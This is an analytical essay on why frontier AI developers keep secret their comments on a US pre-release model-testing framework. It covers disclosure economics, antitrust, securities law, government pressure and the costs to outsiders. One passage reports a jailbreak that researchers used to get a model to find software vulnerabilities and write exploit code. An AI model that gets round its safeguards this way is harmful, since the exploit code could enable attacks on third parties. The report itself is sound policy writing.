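Economists have long asked why companies withhold information that might make them look good. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, companies should end up disclosing it. Their models assume that a seller knows how good its product is and can withhold that information but cannot lie about it, that buyers know the seller has the information, and that disclosing it costs nothing.

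The same reasoning can apply to comments on testing. Suppose the public would score each company from 0 to 1 after reading its comments, with 0 for trying to severely weaken the tests and 1 for requesting much stricter ones. Suppose also that every score is equally likely.

At first, people might assume that a silent company is average and give it 0.5. Every company whose comments deserve more than 0.5 would then do better by publishing. Only companies below 0.5 would stay silent, so people would lower their estimate to 0.25, the average for that group. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would then publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with the worst possible comments has no reason to publish.

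Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling stops when disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors can use the information. People then can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or fairly good news that isn't worth the cost of publishing.

To see where it stops, let *c* be what a company loses by publishing, measured on the same scale as reputation. Let *t* be the score at which a company does equally well by publishing or staying silent. If it publishes, it ends up with *t* − *c*. If it stays silent, people assume it has the average score of companies below *t*, which is *t*/2. Setting *t* − *c* equal to *t*/2 gives *t* = 2*c*, so companies with scores below 2*c* stay silent.

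| Cost of publishing | Companies that stay silent | Share of companies silent | Average score of the silent companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only those at 0 | Almost none | 0 |
| 0.1 | Those below 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Those below 0.6 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 100% | 0.5 |

If publishing has a cost of 0.1, a company whose comments deserve 0.15 would get 0.05 by publishing them and 0.1 by staying silent, so it stays silent. A company whose comments deserve 0.3 publishes them, because it gets 0.2 by doing so. Once the cost reaches 0.5, even a company with perfect comments gains nothing by publishing, because it would get at most 0.5, the same as for staying silent.

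Silence is weak evidence that a company has something to hide. In this example, at a cost of 0.3, some silent companies score 0.55, which is better than the average for all companies. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the cost or the effect on reputation.

According to Lansing, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements for the company "compared to less transparent competitors". This is the most direct statement from any of the three developers that openness has hurt it competitively. Companies list many risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show how much harm the disclosures did. It also concerns disclosures in general and does not mention comments on the framework.

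### Where the model does not fit

The biggest difficulty in applying the model is that each company in it decides alone whether to publish, while the edits were reportedly joint. A company that wanted to release them would probably need its two competitors' permission.

Silence is much more likely when any one company can veto publication. Suppose three companies each have a score, publishing reduces each company's payoff by 0.1, and the document comes out only if all three agree. If it does not come out, the public cannot tell who objected, so a company with good comments loses little by staying silent because people may blame one of the other two. People then estimate each silent company's score at about 0.48, compared with 0.1 if it had decided alone. Each company therefore agrees to publish only if its score is above about 0.58, which has a probability of about 42%. All three agree in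 fewer than 8% of cases, whereas a company acting alone with the same payoff reduction would publish in 80%.

This version still assumes that readers could tell which company asked for what. If the edits contained only agreed positions, publishing them would reveal even less about each company, and a developer unusually committed to testing could not use them to prove its commitment.

The models also assume that the public knows the comments exist and is suspicious enough when it does not see them. Most people have probably never heard of the July edits, and even attentive people can be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory game in which one player knew a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. Guessers guessed too high when the first player was silent, so players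 with fairly low numbers could profit by hiding them.

A single score for reputation is another simplification, because investors, officials and safety campaigners may disagree about which comments are good. A developer might also release only its most public-spirited suggestions, and outsiders could not compare them with ONCD's copy. Grossman and Milgrom's result depends on companies being unable to mislead people in this way.

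### Joint lobbying and antitrust law

Antitrust risk is a weak explanation for keeping joint edits private. The companies' lawyers might have worried about it because competitors that work together can break antitrust law, but American law generally lets competitors lobby the government together.

The rule comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), trucking companies sued railways that had campaigned together for laws that would hurt their business. The court held that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, does not forbid competitors from jointly seeking government action, even if they hope to damage their rivals.

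*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) is closer to the AI talks because it involved the executive branch. A miners' union and large coal companies had asked the labour secretary to set a high minimum wage for firms that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Smaller mines would have struggled to pay it. The court ruled that such joint efforts to influence officials were lawful too. Lawyers call this rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, and joint edits to a White House draft appear to fall well within it.

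The doctrine has limits. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the court allowed a lawsuit against companies accused of opposing their competitors' licence applications, regardless of merit, to keep them out of the market. The doctrine also doesn't protect private deals that competitors make while petitioning the government. If the three developers had agreed to delay their launches or had exchanged pricing plans while they worked on the edits, they could face a claim. Encouragement from officials would not necessarily protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the court held that a price-fixing scheme would not be excused even if government officials had known about it and approved.

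But publishing or withholding the edits would not change whether the companies had lobbied lawfully or made an unlawful deal. At most, publication might give someone a clue that such a deal existed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published joint comments on the AI Action Plan through the Frontier Model Forum.

Antitrust law may be a greater concern when developers exchange technical information. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may offer antitrust protection to companies that share information through the government's vulnerability clearinghouse. The firm advised them to check that what they share meets the act's terms. Its advice does not cover opinions about how the government should test models.

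### What a share offering stops a company from saying

A company that is about to sell shares to the public for the first time has to be careful about publicity. The Securities Act of 1933 generally bars it from offering shares before it has publicly filed a registration statement, which includes a draft of the prospectus. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law, interprets "offer" broadly, so an interview that stirs up interest in the company can count even if nobody mentions the shares.

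Google ran into this problem in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders shortly before its shares went on sale. Google added the interview to its prospectus so that investors could read it alongside the required warnings.

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, the day before Trump signed the June order. Securities law shaped the wording of its announcement. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet set the number or price of the shares and was not offering to sell anything. It cited Rule 135, which allows a short factual notice of a planned offering. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that OpenAI's confidential filing became public a week later.

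Both companies discussed AI policy publicly despite these restrictions. Three days after submitting its draft, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* described as a case for pausing AI development. By 10 June Anthropic had also published its proposals for testing the most capable models and licensing the organisations that evaluate them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that both companies had called for a global slowdown in the same fortnight as their filings. OpenAI also published an essay on state and federal law in July, after its filing.

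A comment on how long the NSA should keep a model looks no more like a sales pitch than those papers did. A comment in which a company boasted about an unreleased model's abilities would be riskier, but the company could remove the boast.

Securities law might still give developers another reason to be cautious about publishing feedback, because investors can sue if a prospectus contains a serious misstatement or leaves out something important. Suppose a developer told officials that a 30-day review would cost it $50 million a week, while its prospectus described such delays as a minor risk. Publishing the comment would expose the contradiction. But the prospectus would be just as misleading if the comment stayed private, so the proper remedy would be to correct the prospectus.

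Google has not published its edits either, although its parent company, Alphabet, was publicly traded long before the June order and so faced no restrictions on a first share sale. The SEC's rule on fair disclosure stops listed companies from giving important information to selected investors before everyone else. The rule does not generally apply to what a company tells government officials, and it would not stop Google from publishing its comments to everyone at once.

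If the share sale was the main obstacle, Anthropic should feel freer to discuss its edits after around 13 December. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it was offering 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion in total, and expected trading to begin the next day. Dealers generally have to provide a prospectus for 25 days after a listing of this kind, and companies tend to stay careful until that period ends. OpenAI ruled out selling shares in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), so an imminent sale is a poor explanation for its continued silence.

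### Government review in the prospectuses

A prospectus has to tell investors anything a reasonable person would consider important when deciding whether to buy. The law journal article *The LLM Public Offering* (WJLTA, 2026) explains that the SEC's Item 105 rule also requires a section on the main risks to the business. A government review that could delay every major product might well count as one of those risks. Before Trump signed the June order, Axios had listed a possible review of this kind among the issues to watch in Anthropic's offering.

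Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October. It has roughly 300 pages, about 94 of them on risks (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In passages that Lansing quotes, Anthropic warned that the kinds of regulation it supports could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, highlighted a related warning that stricter Western rules could help competitors in countries with looser ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, pointed to the risk that Anthropic's public positions could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action".

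These warnings are broad enough to include pre-release testing, but they do not mention the June order or the framework. Anthropic may describe the review elsewhere in the document.

The other companies' filings add little. OpenAI submitted its draft confidentially. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was due to list its shares on 12 June, seven weeks before officials finished the framework, so its prospectus could not have described the final version.

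Even a detailed description of the review would probably not reveal what Anthropic had asked officials to change. Item 105 requires a company to explain how a rule could hurt its business, and Anthropic could do that without mentioning its part in writing the rule.

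## How voluntary the review is, and whether fear of the government keeps developers quiet

Developers may also keep quiet because they need officials' goodwill. The government that asks to test a company's models can restrict its exports or cancel its contracts, so the company might decide that arguing in public isn't worth the risk. How reasonable that fear is depends partly on what happens to a developer that refuses testing.

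### Two meanings of "voluntary"

A review is voluntary in law if no rule requires a company to submit its models, and voluntary in practice if a company can refuse without a serious penalty. The framework appears to be voluntary in law, since the June order does not authorise a licensing requirement and no known federal statute requires developers to submit models before release.

Whether the review is voluntary in practice depends on how likely a developer is to be penalized for refusing and how large the penalty would be. Suppose a review would delay a launch by seven days, and a developer that refused would have a 50% chance of an 18-day suspension. It would lose an average of nine days of sales by refusing, so it would do better to accept. If the chance of a suspension were only 10%, it would lose less than two days on average, so refusing would be the better choice. Developers don't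 know the real odds and have to guess from how officials have treated other companies.

American courts have faced a similar problem in free speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors letters listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminding them that it could recommend prosecutions. The Supreme Court accepted that ignoring the letters would have broken no law, but it ruled against the commission because distributors had reasonably understood them as threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the court confirmed that officials may persuade companies but may not coerce them in order to suppress speech. Judges look at how much power the official has over the company and whether the company took the message as a threat. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech, but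 a company's comments on government policy clearly do.

### The directive that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government directed the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

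In its complaint, Protect Democracy gives ninety minutes as the deadline for complying in one place and as the time the shutdown took in another. Anthropic wrote only that the order took effect immediately.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Most of what is known about the reason comes from Anthropic, which said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code.

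On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, approved of the safeguards on a model that another part of the department had forced off the market.

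The June order's bar on licensing did not protect Anthropic, because officials used a separate power. Export rules allow the Commerce Department to require a single company, by letter, to get a licence for a particular product. The directive probably took this form, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote of "reimposing a license requirement". Protect Democracy said that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

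However, Anthropic was not being punished for refusing a review. The company said that the US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the framework did not yet exist. The episode therefore shows that a developer can be sanctioned even if it cooperates. It is little evidence of what would happen to one that refused, and no developer is publicly known to have turned down an American request to test a model.

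The terms for lifting the controls are better evidence of pressure. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to "adhere to its commitments".

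Anthropic published its own list of commitments the same day. It promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and said its technical staff would work alongside government testers. It also offered computing power for government research and advance copies of its reports on threats. The company said the list combined existing work with new proposals. It is unclear whether Lutnick's condition covers the promise of early access. If it does, Anthropic could face new export controls for withdrawing from a review that is officially voluntary.

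### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this, according to The Information. The request came from ONCD and OSTP. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

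OpenAI confirmed the request two days later. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were participating. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers needed government clearance, although OpenAI described the process as sending names and receiving feedback. If officials could reject a name, their feedback amounted to a veto. A source told Axios that the administration cleared a wider launch on 7 July. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

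Protect Democracy alleged in its complaint that OpenAI had negotiated a "private agreement" with the government. It made the claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but cannot yet prove. OpenAI has said it accepted a request, which need not have involved a written agreement.

No known rule required OpenAI to limit the launch, and the company presented its decision as voluntary. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced the best models from OpenAI's main competitor offline. Altman told staff that the limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. That reasoning makes most sense if he thought officials could otherwise delay the launch.

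The delay may have harmed OpenAI less than it seems. The company planned two more weeks of human testing during the preview, and it had already limited early access to its specialised cyber model through a programme called Daybreak. It might have chosen a gradual launch for GPT-5.6 anyway.

In July, two anonymous people told CNBC that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Daybreak and for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's equivalent, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was voluntary. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes an official as saying that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

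Both accounts could be partly true, because a company might choose its launch date while officials decide which customers get the model early. The records ONCD withheld in October support CNBC's sources on the partner lists, since the earliest message to a developer about trusted partners is dated the day before OpenAI's preview began.

### The dispute over British testing

Testing by UK AISI is also legally voluntary. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. It was the first major model that a developer had withheld from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra about a week earlier.

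Anthropic did not explain the omission. Its launch announcement said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible.

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that ONCD had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to the British institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That policy could cover Mythos 5.1, and the earlier British test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent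 with it if US agencies had already tested that model.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI withheld any particular model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and neither company replied to Kelly before publication.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who said after the model's release that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more critical, calling the decision a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth".

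Anthropic suffered no known penalty for leaving the British institute out. After June, it had good reason to expect worse consequences from disappointing the US government. The British tests therefore look voluntary in practice as well as in law, while the American review looks less so. But Anthropic may have had other reasons to put the US government first, such as an understanding the two had reached when the export controls ended.

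On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the change (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

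This was the government's second reversal in four months. After the first, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile". Unpredictability can put pressure on developers, because a company that cannot tell which requests officials care about most may find it safest to agree to all of them.

### Licensing or collaboration?

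In a licensing system, a company cannot legally sell a product without government permission, which officials can refuse. Some critics think the United States now has something close to this for AI. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that an "informal" licensing regime has existed since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on the government's power.

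The administration describes the process as collaboration and can point to the June order's bar on licensing. Some outside experts also saw progress in how the June dispute ended. Isaac Harris, who runs the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit working on AI and national security, told Reuters that the lifting of the controls showed "there's now a process" for American models.

It goes too far to call the whole system licensing, because no general rule is known to make developers wait for approval before launching a new model. The government did delay or interrupt access to two companies' models, but both companies released them within weeks. Still, "voluntary" is misleading for Anthropic and OpenAI. One has a written warning that the licence requirement could return, and the other gave its strongest model only to selected partners until officials agreed to a wider launch.

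An informal system can also be harder on companies than a formal one. A company that needs a licence can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Roytburg and Nolan noted that critics were concerned that, without published criteria or appeals, officials could favour some companies over others. This may be partly why Anthropic, in its statement on the shutdown, repeated its call for a law and asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

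What developers must do may still be changing. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times did not say whether companies that fail to do so would face a penalty.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had already been penalized for disagreeing openly with the government. Early in 2026 it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk", which, according to Reuters, prevented contractors from using Anthropic's AI in their work for the US military. This kind of penalty affects much more than one contract, because customers that also supply the military may have to stop using the company's products for that work.

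Anthropic sued in March, and that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's action. She found that officials had probably punished the company for making the dispute public, which would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In April an appeals court in Washington, which was hearing a separate challenge, declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case.

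The judge's finding is the best evidence that a developer could reasonably fear retaliation for criticising officials. But the dispute began when Anthropic refused to accept the military's terms, so it does not show that the government would punish a company for publishing its opinion on a 30-day review.

The case also shows that the government depends on AI developers. According to Axios, by the end of April the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models, while the Pentagon was trying to keep the company out. A developer has some protection if officials badly want its model. Smaller companies have less protection and might not be able to afford a long court case.

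### Does dependence on officials explain the silence?

Fear explains why the July edits are still private only if the companies expected that publishing them would anger officials and held back for that reason. None of the three is known to have said that they did. Anthropic came closest when it warned investors of a regulatory backlash against its public positions, but it did not say that this had stopped it from expressing any views.

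People in the industry have complained anonymously about the review process, including the Treasury's role and the uncertainty over who would review their models. They may be anonymous because companies are afraid to criticise officials openly, but people also speak anonymously when their employer forbids interviews or they have promised confidentiality.

A source's anonymity can be weak evidence that a company is afraid to speak publicly. When the export controls ended, an unnamed company source told Reuters that the vulnerabilities that prompted them had been known and patched earlier. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that the vulnerabilities were minor and previously known. The source may have wanted anonymity for personal reasons, but the company was clearly willing to make much the same point under its own name.

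Anthropic and OpenAI also criticised the government while they depended on its decisions. On 12 June, Anthropic's best models were offline and only the Commerce Department could restore them. Anthropic still wrote that it disagreed with the decision, and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Two weeks later, while OpenAI was waiting for permission to launch GPT-5.6 widely, it wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

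Both companies chose their words carefully. Anthropic called the directive "a misunderstanding", and OpenAI said it was helping the administration develop a repeatable process. Fear may have softened their criticism but did not prevent it, so fear seems unlikely to stop them from publishing a suggestion about A/B tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI may have become more cautious later. Anthropic sued the government in March and publicly disputed its evidence in June. By 30 June it was writing about a "constructive resolution" and deeper collaboration, and in September it declined to comment on the British dispute. OpenAI also went from open criticism in June to declining to comment in September. Both companies may have learned from the June restrictions to avoid public arguments. Or they may have had less to complain about once their models were back on sale, or cared less about British access than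 about their own launches. A few statements over seven months are not enough to tell.

If fear were the main reason companies stay silent, the ones officials treated most harshly would probably be the quietest. But Google, which faced no publicly known restriction on a model launch in June, has said no more about its edits than Anthropic, and it said less about the government's actions that month. What happened to its competitors might have frightened Google, and its other dealings with the government, including antitrust cases, could also make it cautious.

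A company can stay quiet out of goodwill, without being threatened. The White House reportedly accepted the request about A/B tests, and a company that got what it wanted has little reason to complain. Publishing the edits could also embarrass officials by showing how much of the framework came from the industry, so a developer hoping for another concession next year might keep the edits private as a courtesy.

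Private lobbying may also work better. In early June OpenAI publicly called for CAISI to be strengthened, but about a week later officials had paused the centre's public reports, according to Gizmodo. The private request about A/B tests reportedly succeeded. These are only two requests, and the second was much easier to grant, but a developer could conclude that it gets more from officials by asking privately.

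## What the secrecy costs others, and what could be published safely

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have gained from talking to officials in private, but many outsiders have to plan around a review whose rules they cannot read. Most of these outsiders' complaints are about the framework itself. Publishing the companies' edits would show who asked for which rule, but publishing the finished text would be more useful to most outsiders.

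Much of the evidence comes from sworn declarations that Protect Democracy filed with its lawsuit. The witnesses risk prosecution if they lie, but Protect Democracy chose people who wanted the government to release the records. They mostly describe losses they expect rather than losses that have already happened.

### Smaller developers and start-ups

Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations about the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. A start-up that hopes to build a frontier model next year therefore has to guess how much time and money a review would take.

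No small developer is publicly known to have delayed a launch or lost a customer for this reason. Most small AI companies build products on larger companies' models rather than training frontier models themselves, so a review affects them mainly by changing when they can use those models.

Tom Chavez is a founding partner of super{set}, a San Francisco firm that starts and funds AI companies. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026), he swore that the June shutdown of Anthropic's models had "hampered" product planning at the firm's companies. One of them sells software that picks the best frontier model for each task, and Chavez said secrecy since June had made this much harder. The declaration doesn't name any fact about a model that the company needed and could not get.

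Chavez also predicted that secret rules would favour established companies and discourage investment in their challengers. But super{set} was about to finance two new AI companies and form a third, so the uncertainty had not stopped it from investing. Chavez was more persuasive about the opportunities that published rules create. Some companies that Chavez co-founded exist because privacy laws created problems that businesses would pay to solve. Outsiders could not build similar companies around secret rules, because they would not know what the rules required.

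### Makers of open-weight models

The framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models, and companies that work with them told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit one voluntarily. The predicted commercial damage is that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them, but no public evidence shows that customers have switched.

The opposing view is that the exclusion helps these companies, which have fewer regulatory obstacles and can release a model while a competitor with a closed model waits up to 30 days. A small company trying to catch up could benefit more from that month than from a government review. But a hospital or bank choosing between two similar models might prefer the reviewed one, so the effect probably depends on the customer.

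Excluding open-weight models from the framework could harm the public more than it harms the companies. A developer can withdraw a closed model after finding a fault but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so testing before release is especially valuable for open-weight models. Nolan noted that the exclusion also seems to leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The Daily Signal has reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

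### Independent evaluators and journalists

Outside researchers do not know what the government tests. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in August that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

Secrecy about what the government tests is likely to make an evaluator with a small budget choose its own tests badly. Suppose there are six dangerous abilities to test for, and the government and the evaluator can each test three. If the evaluator knew which three the government had chosen, it could test the others. If it had to pick at random, the chance of covering all six would be only 1 in 20, and an average of 1.5 abilities would go untested. Some duplication is useful because a second test can catch mistakes in the first. No evaluator is publicly known to have wasted work this way, and officials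 could prevent it by publishing a list of subjects without the test questions.

Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, wants the government to build public, standardised testing tools. He argued in Tech Policy Press, a non-profit news site, that trusted, independent standards are worth the risk that adversaries will read them, according to *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026). Hendrix edits the site.

The secrecy also limits reporting, a more immediate problem that journalists can document. Hendrix swore that the site's coverage had to rely on anonymous sources, inference and officials' descriptions of documents that no journalist had seen. Its reporters wanted to investigate whether the process favoured government insiders or donors but could not, and Hendrix did not allege that it had.

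Hendrix also wrote that reporters have nothing to check when "officials or companies decline to answer questions by pointing to the framework's confidentiality". This suggests that some companies have done this, but Hendrix did not name one or describe a particular refusal, and may have been talking about what could happen.

### Business customers

The best-documented losses are those of Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes AI software for trial lawyers. Its founder, Arthur Rothrock, described them in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026). When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, two of Legion's engineers were using it and Rothrock had four large projects under way. Legion got no warning and went without the model for 18 days. It sued the government on 23 June and dropped the case after regaining access. Its customers lost no service, because Legion had not yet launched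 a product that depended on Fable 5. Rothrock did not quantify the damage.

Officials used export controls to impose the shutdown seven weeks before they finished the framework, so the framework's secrecy did not cause this loss. Rothrock's complaint about secrecy concerns a decision Legion faced afterward, whether to move engineers from product development to building backups in case another model disappeared overnight. Rothrock wrote that the right choice depended "almost entirely" on what was in the framework.

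That probably overstates how much Legion would learn from the text. The Commerce Department can use its export powers whatever is in a voluntary framework, so Legion might need a backup even if it could read the framework in full. It would learn more from the reasons for the June directive and the conditions for lifting it. The framework could still help if it explained how officials treat the customers of a reviewed model. Legion also does not know whether its competitors are among the roughly 100 organisations that reportedly got early access to Mythos 5.

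### Legislators and allied governments

At the end of August, California's legislature was about to vote on SB 813, a bill to create a state commission and a voluntary system for independent organisations to assess AI systems. State senator Josh Becker, who supports the bill, said in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026) that legislators could not decide whether to copy, complement or depart from the federal framework because none of them could read it.

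State legislators had to work without the framework's text. That much is documented, but the resulting harm is a prediction. Becker worried that California and Washington would duplicate or contradict each other's work, and that federal officials would claim their policy overrides state law. Becker did not identify a clause that legislators had dropped or delayed because of the secrecy. A voluntary framework would not normally override state law on its own, but a state that could read it would at least know where a dispute might arise.

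Among allied governments, Britain has the clearest documented loss, since UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its September launch. If letting American agencies go first was a standing policy, publishing it would have allowed British testers to plan for the delay, though they would not have received the model any sooner.

Other allies do not know whether they might qualify as trusted partners, and their citizens face uncertainty too. All of Legion's software developers except Rothrock are based in Canada, and the June directive treated Canadians like citizens of hostile countries. Rothrock was hiring without knowing whether the framework allows similar restrictions.

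### The letter of 9 September

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the effort. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left.

Their reasons for wanting the text differed. Adam Thierer of R Street had criticised the arrangement as a "de facto licensing regime" that could burden companies more than President Biden's policies did. ARI, which wants stronger federal rules, had argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Both groups need the text to find out whether their fears are justified.

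The coalition asked for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", but not for the developers' comments. It accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. It also sent copies of its request to the leaders of both parties in Congress, arguing that legislators needed the framework's text while writing their own rules.

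Officials may have spoken to the coalition privately, but they did not publish the framework. Seven weeks later, ONCD refused to release any part of it to Protect Democracy.

### Lori Trahan's case for a civilian agency

Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", but under the June order the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered.

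On 23 July Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The bill would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the new official to propose regulations publicly and invite comments. So a developer that wanted to change a draft rule would normally make its case where competitors could read and answer it.

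The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes several other duties to disclose information:

- Large developers would publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, along with a redacted version of a yearly independent audit.
- The very largest would also give a licensed outside organisation unredacted access to their records.
- If the commerce secretary suspended a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Congress would receive a copy, and the developer could seek a quick hearing.

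A civilian agency can still be secretive. The Commerce Department, for example, sent Anthropic the June directive without explaining its security concern in detail, and it houses CAISI, which has stopped publishing its research. The duties to answer comments and give reasons would matter more than the choice of department. An agency without the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers might also be worse at judging some cyber risks.

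The bill would exempt the outside organisations' assessment reports from FOIA, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *HR9925*. Trahan's summary does not mention government testing before release, so the White House could probably keep its framework alongside the new law. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that the bill would override some state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

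The sponsors had circulated a discussion draft before introducing the bill. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that later signed the September letter, criticised the draft. According to a statement posted on Capitol Releases, Trahan said the sponsors had worked with the group to address its concerns, and the group endorsed the new version. Becker described a similar case in California, where consumer advocates dropped their opposition to SB 813 after legislators publicly removed a liability clause.

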